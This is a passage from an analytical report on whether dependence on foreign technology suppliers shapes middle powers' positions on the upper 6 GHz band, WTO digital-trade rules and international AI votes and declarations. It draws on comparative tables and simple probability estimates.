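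Brazil and Mexico are more surprising. On 7 December the only option under consideration for the Americas was no change, but eight days later both countries had a footnote of their own. Mexico's move had some precedent. It had opened only the lower part of the band to Wi-Fi in February 2023, according to ABI Research's *WRC-23 to Be a Pivotal Moment for the Future of Wi-Fi* (2023), and had asked for further study of mobile use. Mexico did not stay on the American side, even though it sends around four-fifths of its exports to the United States.

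### Brazil's reversal

Anatel, Brazil's telecom regulator, opened the whole band to Wi-Fi in 2021. Maia (2025), a critic of Anatel's later decisions, traces how its position changed in a presentation given to network operators. In February 2023 Anatel's president called the matter closed. That December Anatel asked for the footnote, and its president called getting it a great victory for Brazil. On 31 December 2024 the board reassigned the upper part of the band to mobile networks. *Divisão da frequência de 6ghz entre o Wi-Fi e a telefonia móvel* (2025), a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, argues that the board did so without an impact analysis or adequate consultation.

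In July 2026 the finance ministry also expressed doubts, telling Anatel that nobody had yet demonstrated the net benefits of dividing the band (Bucco, 2026, *Fazenda aponta incertezas na divisão da faixa de 6 GHz*). The ministry did not recommend either use. Anatel's board nevertheless voted unanimously on 11 August to restrict Wi-Fi to the lower part of the band, a rule that becomes mandatory on 1 March 2027 (Moura, 2026, *Wi-Fi perde espaço para celulares após decisão da Anatel*).

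Anatel now plans an auction by 2028. TeleSemana's *Brasil quiere subastar la banda de 6 GHz, con obligaciones de hacer* (2026) describes three blocks of 200 MHz and one of 100 MHz, with commitments to build data centres in the North, Northeast and Centre-West. In October, internet providers asked for more studies and a delay, according to Gullino's *Associação de provedores manifesta preocupação com leilão previsto pela Anatel* (2026).

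Dependence on Huawei does not explain the timing. Huawei was already one of Brazil's main suppliers in 2021, when Anatel chose Wi-Fi. Politics could explain it, because Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was friendlier to China than Bolsonaro, became president in January 2023. But Anatel's president still called the matter closed a month later.

Anatel itself gives more mundane reasons in slides on gov.br, citing demand for spectrum and global trends. It says each operator needs at least 100 MHz, and ideally 200 MHz, for technologies such as 6G. Brazil has three large mobile operators, which matches the three 200 MHz blocks in the planned auction.

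Other Latin American countries have taken frequencies back from Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi 6E Insights Newsletter* (2021) listed Chile and Honduras among the countries that had opened the whole band. By December 2025 Sbeglia Nin listed Chile as having only the lower part open, and Watson's *6 GHz benchmark updated for 2025* reports that the same was true of Honduras. Politics may have played a part in Honduras, which established diplomatic relations with China in 2023, but Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and El Salvador had established relations earlier and kept the whole band open. In June 2026 Costa Rica allowed higher-power Wi-Fi across all of it, according to Gaurav (2026).

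### Fourteen middle powers compared

Of the 90 countries and territories in Sbeglia Nin's table, 12 had opened the whole band to Wi-Fi. Ten were in the Americas, including Brazil, whose entry is now out of date. The other two were Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

PolicyTracker's *6 GHz benchmark updated for 2026* counts 22 countries that plan to allow mobile networks in at least part of the upper 6 GHz band, 12 of them in Asia. *Upper 6 GHz Readiness* (2026), by the mobile industry group GSMA, says countries with more than 80 per cent of the world's population support mobile use. GSMA can hardly reach that total without counting most of Region 1, where many states have made no decision of their own. European Union members, for example, are waiting for a joint decision. Cullen International's *Upper 6 GHz band EU member states wait for EU level decisions* (2026) notes that an advisory group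 recommended giving mobile networks priority in most of the band.

The table covers 14 middle powers whose regulators have chosen a use or published a plan. "Mobile" means that mobile networks get all or most of the upper band.

| State | Main network suppliers | Security patron | Upper 6 GHz band | Pattern it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia | None | Mobile | Both |
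| Mexico | Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia | None | Mobile | Both |
| Indonesia | Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson, Nokia | None | Mobile | Both |
| India | Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung | None | Mobile | Patron |
| Vietnam | Ericsson, Nokia, Viettel (domestic) | None | Mobile | Patron |
| Thailand | Huawei, ZTE | United States | Mobile | Supplier |
| United Arab Emirates | Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia | United States | Mobile | Supplier |
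| Australia | Ericsson, Nokia | United States | Mobile | Neither |
| Britain | Ericsson, Nokia | United States | Mobile | Neither |
| Canada | Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung | United States | Wi-Fi | Both |
| South Korea | Samsung, Ericsson, Nokia | United States | Wi-Fi | Both |
| Saudi Arabia | Huawei, Nokia, Ericsson | United States | Wi-Fi | Patron |
| Colombia | Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia | United States | Wi-Fi | Patron |
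| Argentina | Huawei, Nokia, Ericsson | None | Wi-Fi | Neither |

A state fits the supplier pattern if it chose mobile networks and Huawei or ZTE is a main supplier, or if it chose Wi-Fi and neither company is. It fits the patron pattern if it chose Wi-Fi and relies on the United States for security, or if it chose mobile networks and does not rely on the United States.

Seven of the 14 states fit the supplier pattern, no better than a coin toss. Five of the eight that buy heavily from Huawei or ZTE chose mobile (63 per cent), as did four of the other six (67 per cent). Nine states fit the patron pattern: four of the eight under American protection chose Wi-Fi, compared with one of the other six. But picking five of the 14 states at random would give at least four under American protection about 24 per cent of the time.

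This hand-built table is only suggestive, because the supplier column relies on widely reported contracts rather than measured market shares, and a different choice of states could change the counts. Mexico is hard to classify because its operators use several suppliers and because, in practice, it depends on the United States for security even without an alliance. Britain's split of the band also gives the United States part of what it wants.

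The date of the decision separates the two groups much better. All five Wi-Fi states opened the band before the 2023 conference, and all nine mobile states settled on mobile use after it. Brazil did both, choosing Wi-Fi before the conference and mobile afterwards. Early on, regulators had little reason to expect mobile equipment for these frequencies. Once China and then India had backed mobile use, a very large market became likely. Soares (2025), who speaks for Brazil's large operators, says use of the band depends on affordable equipment being available on a commercial scale. China may therefore have influenced other countries through the size of its market, much as in the model of Broner and colleagues, even if none of Huawei's customers feared retaliation.

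### What network suppliers and operators have in common

In most of the earlier cases, a supplier's commercial interest matched its home state's policy. Here, Ericsson and Nokia want the same result as Huawei, although the European group was reluctant to support it in Dubai and the United States opposed it. This makes it possible to ask whether governments respond to what a supplier sells or where it comes from.

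The comparison suggests that the supplier's home country mattered little. India, Vietnam, Australia and Britain chose mobile networks although they buy their 5G equipment mainly from firms outside China. If suppliers influenced these governments, they did so as sellers of base stations, whatever their home country. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Pushes 6 GHz Wi-Fi Strategy Against China* (2026) reports that experts at a Washington briefing in May 2026 described a contest between American Wi-Fi and cellular infrastructure backed by China. That description does not fit Australia, which bans Huawei from 5G, so Ericsson and Nokia will probably sell most of the equipment for its upper 6 GHz band.

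The data cannot show the effect of depending on network suppliers in general, because there is no comparison group. All 14 states buy mobile networks, and all use American chips, software and online platforms.

Suppliers may not have needed to influence anyone, because mobile operators want the band for themselves. More spectrum lets them carry more traffic, and a licence keeps competitors off their frequencies. American operators are the best evidence for this. They cannot use Huawei equipment in 5G, yet IEEE ComSoc reports that their association reacted to China's 2023 decision by demanding more 5G spectrum from Congress. *The US-China tech battle no one is talking about*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, criticises them for still lobbying to overturn the 2020 decision.

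Brazil's domestic dispute followed the same lines. Soares praised Anatel's decision on behalf of the large mobile operators, while Abrint, an association of internet providers, wanted the whole band for Wi-Fi. TeleSemana's *Brasil busca definir el destino de la banda de 6 GHz* (2026) reports that Abrint would also have accepted Wi-Fi in the upper part wherever mobile networks were not using it. Both camps were defending their own businesses. Governments also have an interest, because they can raise money or secure investment by auctioning licences but not by opening a band to everyone.

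Operators' interests are therefore a confounder, and counting more mobile decisions cannot remove it. A better test would use a rule on which operators and their suppliers disagree, such as one that made operators replace equipment early and so increased their suppliers' sales.

More countries will go on record at the next radio conference, in 2027, because others in Region 3 can ask to join the footnote that names Cambodia, Laos and the Maldives. In slides on the conference, Ericsson expects China, Vietnam, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines to join. The decisions of Singapore and Vietnam will be the most informative, since both rely mainly on Ericsson and Nokia for 5G. If they don't join but Huawei's customers do, the supplier's home country will look more important than it does now.

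## Negotiations on data flows and digital trade

All 14 middle powers compared on the 6 GHz band use American software, cloud services and online platforms, so that dispute could not show whether relying on them affects a government's position. Negotiations on digital trade are a more direct test because they concern how freely the American suppliers can do business abroad. The main forum is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members rarely vote. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

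### What governments are negotiating

A rule on data flows stops governments from restricting the transfer of data abroad for business purposes. It lets an American cloud company serve a bank in Jakarta from a data centre in Singapore. A related rule bans data localisation, the requirement that companies store or process data inside the country. In 2018, for example, India required payment companies to store data on Indian transactions only in India.

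WTO members also negotiate over customs duties on electronic transmissions. They agreed in 1998 not to charge any, and they renewed this moratorium regularly until 2026, as IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) recounts. Under the moratorium, if a country charges a 10 per cent duty on imported software, an importer pays $50 in duty on a $500 program that arrives on a disc but nothing on the same program as a download. India and South Africa have argued that developing countries lose revenue as trade moves online. Supporters of the moratorium reply that local businesses would pay most of the duty. Governments can charge value-added tax on downloads with or without the moratorium.

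All of these rules favour firms that sell digital services across borders, the largest of which are American. But localisation does not necessarily shut out the largest firms, because they can afford to build data centres in big markets. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have data centres in both India and Indonesia. A small foreign competitor may find a local-storage rule much harder to meet.

If dependence makes countries defend their suppliers, those that rely heavily on American platforms should support free data flows and the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. They should oppose both if dependence makes them want more control.

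### The Osaka declaration

Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, promoted "Data Free Flow with Trust" at the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019. Global Affairs Canada's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019) lists 24 signatories, 17 of them G20 members and seven of them guests. The United States, China, Brazil, Japan and South Korea signed. India, Indonesia and South Africa were the only G20 members that did not.

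The declaration committed its signatories to very little. It affirms the importance of policy discussions about data and gives political backing to the WTO's e-commerce talks. China could sign it even though a Chinese law in force since 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and other important data in the country. Palit (2019) notes that China's position on data flows was close to that of the three countries that refused to sign. They differed from China mainly in opposing the WTO talks, which they had not joined at the time.

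Indonesia cited data protection as its reason for abstaining at the G20, according to *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (Anya, 2019). India and South Africa had sent the WTO a joint paper questioning the moratorium earlier that month, and Palit writes that few people expected India to sign after that. Although Indonesia had refused to sign, it relaxed its localisation rule in October 2019 so that most private companies could store data abroad.

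The United States and China both signed, so the three countries that refused were not siding with either supplier state. All three bought Chinese network equipment and used American platforms, but neither dependence was enough to make them sign a declaration that imposed almost no obligations.

### The United States drops its own proposals

The WTO talks began in December 2017, when 71 members agreed to explore rules on e-commerce, and became formal negotiations in January 2019 (IISD, *WTO Joint Initiative on E-Commerce State of Play*, 2024). The Trump administration had pressed for the talks. The United States proposed free data flows, a ban on data localisation and limits on governments' access to source code.

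In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for all three proposals because it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies at home. The companies' lobby groups still supported the proposals, so the American government and American suppliers now disagreed.

This reversal is informative because America's position changed while its customers' dependence on its technology stayed the same. Any government that had supported free data flows to please Washington no longer had that reason. Japan did not change course. Three days after the American announcement, it concluded an agreement with the European Union that protects data flows between them and restricts localisation. The talks were too far advanced to drop in three days, but Japan went on to bring the agreement into force in July 2024, so its support for data flows seems to have been its own policy.

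The negotiators published a text in July 2024. Of the 91 members then taking part, nine did not endorse it: Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Paraguay, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. The other 82 supported it, according to Hinrich Foundation's *What is behind the e-commerce standoff at the WTO*. Digital Watch's *WTO faces crucial test amid Trump's tariff gambit* reports that the United States wanted more work on the exception for essential security interests. India and South Africa had never joined the talks.

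By 2026, the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce had lost most of what American cloud companies had wanted from it. A factsheet attached to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a press release from the Australian foreign ministry and its partners, describes rules on electronic signatures, invoices, spam and consumer protection. It also describes a ban on customs duties and says members may review the ban after five years. It mentions no guarantee of data flows and no ban on local storage requirements.

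The list of supporters is therefore a misleading measure of alignment. Japan and South Korea endorsed the text, as China did, while Brazil and Indonesia stayed out, as the United States did. Counting these positions mechanically would place two of America's closest allies with China, and countries that run on American platforms with Washington. But the countries that stayed out had different reasons. Washington was worried about the text's security exception, while India and South Africa objected to subgroups of members writing WTO rules at all.

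The same odd coalition reappeared in 2026. On 28 March, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to bring the agreement into force among themselves once 45 of them have accepted it. The United States, which had once pressed for the talks, did not join (Kanth, *JSI plurilateral on e-commerce concludes without US participation*, 2026). In July it joined Brazil, India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, while China and Singapore defended it, according to Trade β Blog (2026). Pakistan reportedly objected only to using the WTO's staff and institutions for an agreement that not all members had approved, not to the rules themselves. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the ratification documents, and the European Union defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026).

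### The end of the moratorium

The moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to renew it. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) gives the fullest account of who was responsible. Its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension.

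Those two numbers add up to the WTO's full membership of 166, so India, Indonesia and South Africa must have been among the 164, although all three had resisted earlier extensions. But agreeing at the WTO may mean only that a member did not object. The count also comes from a government with an interest in making the opposition look small.

Brazil may have objected to the length of the extension rather than demanded the right to charge duties. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to a dispute over that length. The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of trade liberalisation, reports that participants from Africa, South America and Asia largely blamed the United States, which had made a permanent ban its main goal. By October the members had still not revived the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General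 Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Turkey belongs to NATO, so its role does not fit the idea that countries follow their security patron. It also does not fit the idea that they follow their technology suppliers, because Turkey and Brazil use American platforms much as their neighbours do.

After the conference, on 1 April, 23 other members promised to keep to the moratorium, including Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Britain (Digital Policy Alert's *WTO members joint statement on maintaining the moratorium on customs duties* (2026)). On 7 May a smaller group made a separate pact not to charge each other such duties. The Nation, a Thai newspaper, counted 18 members besides the United States, while Digital Policy Alert's *Joint Statement on Electronic Commerce and Commitment to Maintain Moratorium* (2026) names 17, again including Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Mexico.

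Many of these states made no new concession by joining the pact. At least eight of the 17 named partners, including Australia, Japan, Mexico and Singapore, had already promised in trade agreements with the United States not to charge such duties. Because they had traded with the United States on these terms for years, their joining is weak evidence of pressure in 2026.

### Six customers compared

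The table lists the positions of six middle powers and the platforms that people there use most. The platform descriptions are approximate. Businesses in all six countries buy much of their cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so dependence on these cloud providers varies too little to explain why the countries' positions differ.

| State | Search and messaging | Osaka declaration, 2019 | WTO e-commerce text, 2024 | No-duty pact, May 2026 |
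|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Google and WhatsApp dominate | Refused | Outside the talks | Absent |
| Indonesia | Google and WhatsApp dominate | Refused | Did not endorse | Absent |
| South Africa | Google and WhatsApp dominate | Refused | Outside the talks | Absent |
| Brazil | Google and WhatsApp dominate | Signed | Did not endorse | Absent |
| Japan | Google leads in search, LINE in messaging | Signed | Endorsed | Joined |
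| South Korea | Naver rivals Google, KakaoTalk leads in messaging | Signed | Endorsed | Joined |

Japan and South Korea, the two countries with strong local alternatives to American platforms, joined the American pact, and the four without such alternatives stayed out. If dependence on a supplier led countries to support its home state, one would expect the opposite. If two of the six had joined at random, the chance of it being these two would have been one in 15.

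Japan and South Korea are also the richest of the six countries in the table and the only ones with bilateral defence treaties with the United States. Both have firms that sell games, entertainment and online services abroad and so benefit from the same rules as American companies. Any of these differences could explain the result, and six countries are too few to show which one does. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that using American platforms leads governments to support American digital trade rules.

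Brazil offers some evidence that dependence can lead to demands for local control instead. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, Dilma Rousseff's government proposed to make internet companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but Congress passed the country's internet law in 2014 without that requirement. South Africa published a draft policy in 2021 that would have required companies to keep copies of some data in the country. India's rule on payment data is the strictest of these measures, and it is in force.

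But countries that depend less on foreign platforms have also demanded localisation. South Korea refused in 2007 and again in 2016 to let Google take detailed map data abroad, partly because it feared North Korea could use the data. The refusals also helped Naver and Kakao, which offer their own maps. Localisation can appeal both to countries with domestic platforms to protect and to those hoping to create some. Brazil relies heavily on American platforms but has no general requirement to store data locally. Localisation therefore isn't closely related to dependence.

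### What the American trade agreements require

The second Trump administration has sought digital rules mainly through agreements with individual countries. It signed with Malaysia and Cambodia on 26 October 2025 and with Indonesia in February 2026. The table compares the main digital and security clauses in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) with those in the Indonesian text reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026).

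| Subject | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the WTO | "shall support multilateral adoption of a permanent moratorium" | The same, "immediately and without conditions" |
| New digital trade agreements that threaten essential American interests | "shall consult with the United States" first | "shall communicate with the United States" first |
| Data | Ensure transfers "across trusted borders" | Ensure transfers "across trusted borders" |
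| Firms on American blacklists | Cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions" | Cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions" |
| American export controls | "align with all unilateral export controls in force" | "align with U.S. export controls" |

The moratorium clause commits each government to a position in an international body before the other members decide. In this it resembles Italy's contracts with Marconi. The Malaysian version also binds the United States, while the Indonesian one binds only Indonesia. Digital Policy Alert's *United States-Cambodia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including provisions on customs duties* (2025) records that the Cambodian agreement also covers duties on electronic transmissions.

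Malay Mail (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, insisted that consulting the United States did not mean asking for its approval. The wording supports him, but another article in both agreements allows the United States to respond if its partner signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement "with a country that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If consultations fail, the United States can terminate the agreement and bring back the higher tariff it announced in April 2025. Malaysia can still sign a trade deal with China, for example, but it would risk that higher tariff.

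The clause on blacklists comes closest to a rule about network suppliers. It refers to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that others may not supply with American technology without a licence. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The United States could therefore cite the clause against a Malaysian operator's contract with Huawei, such as U Mobile's for the second 5G network. But the clause only requires cooperation within the limits of domestic law, and the main articles of the two agreements do not ban any network supplier by name.

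The negotiators wrote much firmer language where they wanted it. Malaysia promised not to buy reactors or nuclear fuel from certain countries unless no other supplier offers comparable terms. An annex to the Indonesian agreement lets foreign ships install undersea telecom cables in Indonesian waters, except ships associated with a "country of concern".

American technology firms gained much from these agreements. In endorsements published by USTR, the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group, welcomed the Indonesian deal's provisions on data and duties, which it said had been priorities "for nearly a decade". Malaysia also promised not to make American social media platforms and online services pay into a domestic fund, according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The Trump administration had obtained from individual countries promises on data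 flows that its predecessor had stopped seeking at the WTO.

### Signed but not in force

Malaysia's agreement takes effect 60 days after both sides confirm they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In July 2026 the government had not decided whether to ratify it and planned to consult members of parliament first (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). Five opposition members had already sued the prime minister and the government over the agreement, and by June the government had asked the court to dismiss the case (The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026)).

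Indonesia's agreement takes effect 90 days after the same exchange of notices. The White House said in February that both countries would complete their procedures "in the coming weeks", but in October Indonesia's state news agency, Antara, still called the agreement "proposed" (*Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal*, 2026). When Cambodia and the United States signed their agreement, both countries also still had to ratify it, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine (*U.S., Cambodia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement*, 2025).

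The American side of the bargain has also become uncertain. In return for these promises, the three countries received a tariff of 19 per cent on most goods, instead of the 24 to 49 per cent announced in April 2025. But in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. The administration has since turned to other trade laws, and in July it imposed a 10 per cent duty on countries it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Juwita (2026) reports in *Indonesia seeks better US tariff terms after 10% forced-labor duty* that Indonesia responded by seeking better terms.

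Malaysia may soon face higher tariffs than its agreement provides for. The United States has proposed further tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of excess production capacity, and has indicated a range of 18 to 25 per cent for Malaysia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). Johari Ghani, the current trade minister, told parliament on 1 December that the total could reach 28 per cent, combining 18 per cent for excess capacity with the existing 10 per cent (Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026)). He wants the total capped at the agreed 19 per cent. But the agreement lets either side add tariffs "to remedy unfair trade practices", so the United States can argue that the increase is allowed.

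### Technology supply or access to the American market

The agreements suggest that the United States' main source of leverage is access to its market. The rewards are mostly lower tariffs, and the stated penalty for an unwelcome trade deal is a higher tariff. The main articles contain no threat to cut off cloud services or software. This is close to Hirschman's theory, in which a government gives way because it would lose more than its partner if trade stopped, and it has little to do with who supplies that government's technology.

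Antara News puts Indonesia's exports to the United States at $31 billion in 2025. Lowering the tariff from the April 2025 rate of 32 per cent to 19 per cent would save about $4 billion a year, or 13 per cent of those exports, if every product faced the tariff and trade volumes stayed the same. Exemptions and lost sales make the true figure different, but no plausible dispute over data storage would cost Indonesia as much.

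Technology does appear in one clause. If the United States decides that Malaysia or Indonesia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it applies its export controls. Those controls cover advanced AI chips, which Malaysia's fast-growing data centres need. The clause doesn't commit the United States to anything, but it gives Malaysia and Indonesia reason to think that their access to chips could depend on how they behave.

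It is much less clear whether these levers changed how any country acted at the WTO. Malaysia joined both the April statement and the May pact, but it had already endorsed the 2024 text, which also banned duties, so it would probably have joined without the clause. Cambodia is not listed as a participant in either.

Indonesia is a better test because it had opposed the moratorium. In 2018 it created customs categories for downloaded software and set the duty at zero, so that it could raise the duty later. If USTR's account is right, Indonesia accepted an extension in Yaoundé about a month after it signed the American agreement. South Africa, which had signed no such agreement, did not block the extension either. Indonesia then stayed out of the May pact, which the clause did not require it to join. The evidence is consistent with the American agreement having little or no effect, and since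 it is not yet in force, it could hardly have obliged Indonesia to do anything.

Brazil's case shows that control over market access does not guarantee the United States influence. Brazil is one of the largest users of American platforms and, like Indonesia, sends a little over a tenth of its exports to the United States. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent, partly in response to the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro. Seven months later in Yaoundé, Brazil took the most visible stand against the United States by blocking the extension that Washington wanted. The tariffs may have made Brazil less willing to compromise, or its government may have held the same view all along.

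## Votes and declarations on AI, 2023 to 2026

Most countries get the chips and cloud services behind AI from American firms, and the recent trade agreements gave Malaysia and Indonesia a reason to worry about future chip supplies. Since 2023, governments have also taken positions on AI in summit declarations, at the UN and at the ITU. The United States was almost alone in its position on a few of these texts, so it is possible to see how many of its customers joined it.

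### Who hosts, runs and equips the data centres

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu asked how much AI computing each country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the accelerators (specialised chips that train and run AI models). They examined nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market.

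ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had accelerators, and they were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had equipment suitable for training new models, while the other nine had equipment that could mainly run existing ones. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. These totals include regions in the companies' home countries, so they do not show how much computing each supplier state's firms provide abroad.

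*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar census that divided the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only use it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI computing. Most countries are in the desert, and their companies have to rent computing abroad. A country with no foreign-owned data centres may therefore depend on foreign suppliers more than a country with several.

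A domestic data centre also gives a government less control than it might seem. American and Chinese laws can require companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and the data centre's owner still needs new chips from the same few suppliers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell "sovereign" AI products to governments worried about this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that these products can increase domestic control over computing and data but often only rearrange dependence. Even close allies rely on American clouds for sensitive work. Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* mentions reports that GCHQ and MI5, two British intelligence agencies, store their secrets on Amazon's platform.

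The census of nine providers leaves out national supercomputers and the data centres that firms build for their own use. Dependence on chips also hardly varies, which is a bigger problem for a study of votes. Outside China, almost every country with accelerators gets them from Nvidia or another American designer, so chip dependence cannot explain why two of those countries vote differently.

### American chips and Chinese models

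A bank in Jakarta could run a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips rented in a data centre that Alibaba operates in Indonesia. The computing would take place in Indonesia, but the cloud and the model would be Chinese and the chips American.

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have spread quickly. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, models from Chinese developers made up about 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, and those from American developers about 16 per cent. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one engineer may download a model many times, while a company may serve millions of people from a single copy. Microsoft, which competes with the Chinese developers, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had roughly half of the market in Belarus and Cuba and over 40 per cent in Russia. DeepSeek's share in Africa was much lower,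 but higher than in the West.

Chips create more supplier dependence than downloaded models do. If China stopped a developer from serving Indonesia, the bank could keep running the copy it had. It would miss later versions, and switching to another open model would take weeks of testing and adaptation. Chips wear out and become outdated, nobody can copy them, and no supplier outside the United States can yet replace Nvidia at a similar scale. A country could therefore use only Chinese models and still depend more on the United States. Paid access to an American model over the internet creates a third kind of exposure, because the supplier can cut it off overnight.

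The American government has shown it is willing to ration chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries and exempted 18 close partners. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but by then governments had known for four months how it would treat them.

### Texts that almost everyone supported

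The first international declaration on the risks of advanced AI came from a summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called for cooperation. All 28 countries represented there signed, including the United States and China, as did the European Union. The declaration therefore cannot show which governments would follow a supplier.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led one in March on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China led one in July on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. More than 120 states co-sponsored the American text and more than 140 the Chinese one, so at least 67 of the 193 members must have co-sponsored both. The resolutions therefore don't help separate the United States' technology customers from China's.

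The Seoul summit of May 2024 is slightly more useful as evidence. China took part but did not sign the ministerial statement. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union did, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, where Huawei is a major network supplier. Their dependence on Huawei did not stop these four from signing without China. But China may not have minded, in which case signing carried no risk for them.

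### Paris without Washington and London

The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. The United States and Britain declined. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

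Britain was the only prominent customer to take the same position as the United States. Its government denied following Washington, and its stated concern about security is at least plausible, since the statement said much less about security than the Bletchley declaration that Britain had sponsored. Even if Britain wanted to please Washington, its reliance on American cloud services would be a weak explanation, because Japan, Germany and Canada also rely on them and all signed the statement.

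When governments decided whether to sign the Paris declaration, the chip rule was public and the new administration had not yet withdrawn it. Britain, which did not sign, was among the 18 exempt partners, so it had little to gain on chips by staying close to Washington. India and Switzerland both faced caps and had good reason to seek an exemption, but both signed, and India co-chaired the summit. If fear of losing chips had been decisive, these two countries would probably have been more cautious than Britain.

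However, nobody has shown that the United States asked other governments not to sign. A customer state can comply with a supplier state's wish only if it knows about the wish and thinks the supplier takes it seriously.

### A vote that the United States asked for

The UN's scientific panel on AI is a clearer test because the United States objected openly and asked for a recorded vote. The resolution that created the panel gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years (UN General Assembly, 2025). They are to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025 (Spain's foreign ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025).

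Six months later the Secretary-General proposed the 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* describes the meeting of 12 February 2026. The American delegate called the panel and a related dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, with Ukraine saying it supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

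If customers vote with their supplier states, countries that rely on American cloud services and chips should have voted no, or at least abstained. The table groups 56 of these countries by their ties to the United States. It also shows how many joined a statement welcoming the panel. Cyprus read out the statement for the European Union and 15 other states.

| States supplied mainly by US firms | Number | Sided with Washington | Did not | Joined the EU's statement |
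|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members other than the US | 31 | 0 | 31 | 28 |
| EU members outside NATO | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Treaty allies in Asia and the Pacific | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Latin America | 16 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 1 | 55 | 34 |

The classification is approximate and covers only cloud services and chips, because several of these countries have Huawei phone networks. The five Pacific and Asian allies are Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand. The Latin American group leaves out Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose relations with the United States have been hostile. Although the group's row shows a zero, Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, said it regretted that anyone had called a vote, and Mexico said the same.

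One state in 56 is very little support for a supplier state. Suppose dependence had given each of these countries just a 10 per cent chance of voting no. The probability of seeing one no vote or none would then be

0.9⁵⁶ + 56 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁵ ≈ 0.02

That calculation treats every country's decision as independent, but those of European Union members are not. If the EU's 27 members count as one decision, the table has 30 decisions and the probability rises to about 18 per cent. If the chance of following Washington were 25 per cent, the probability of this result would still be only about two in a thousand. The vote therefore rules out a large effect of dependence on this question, but not a small one.

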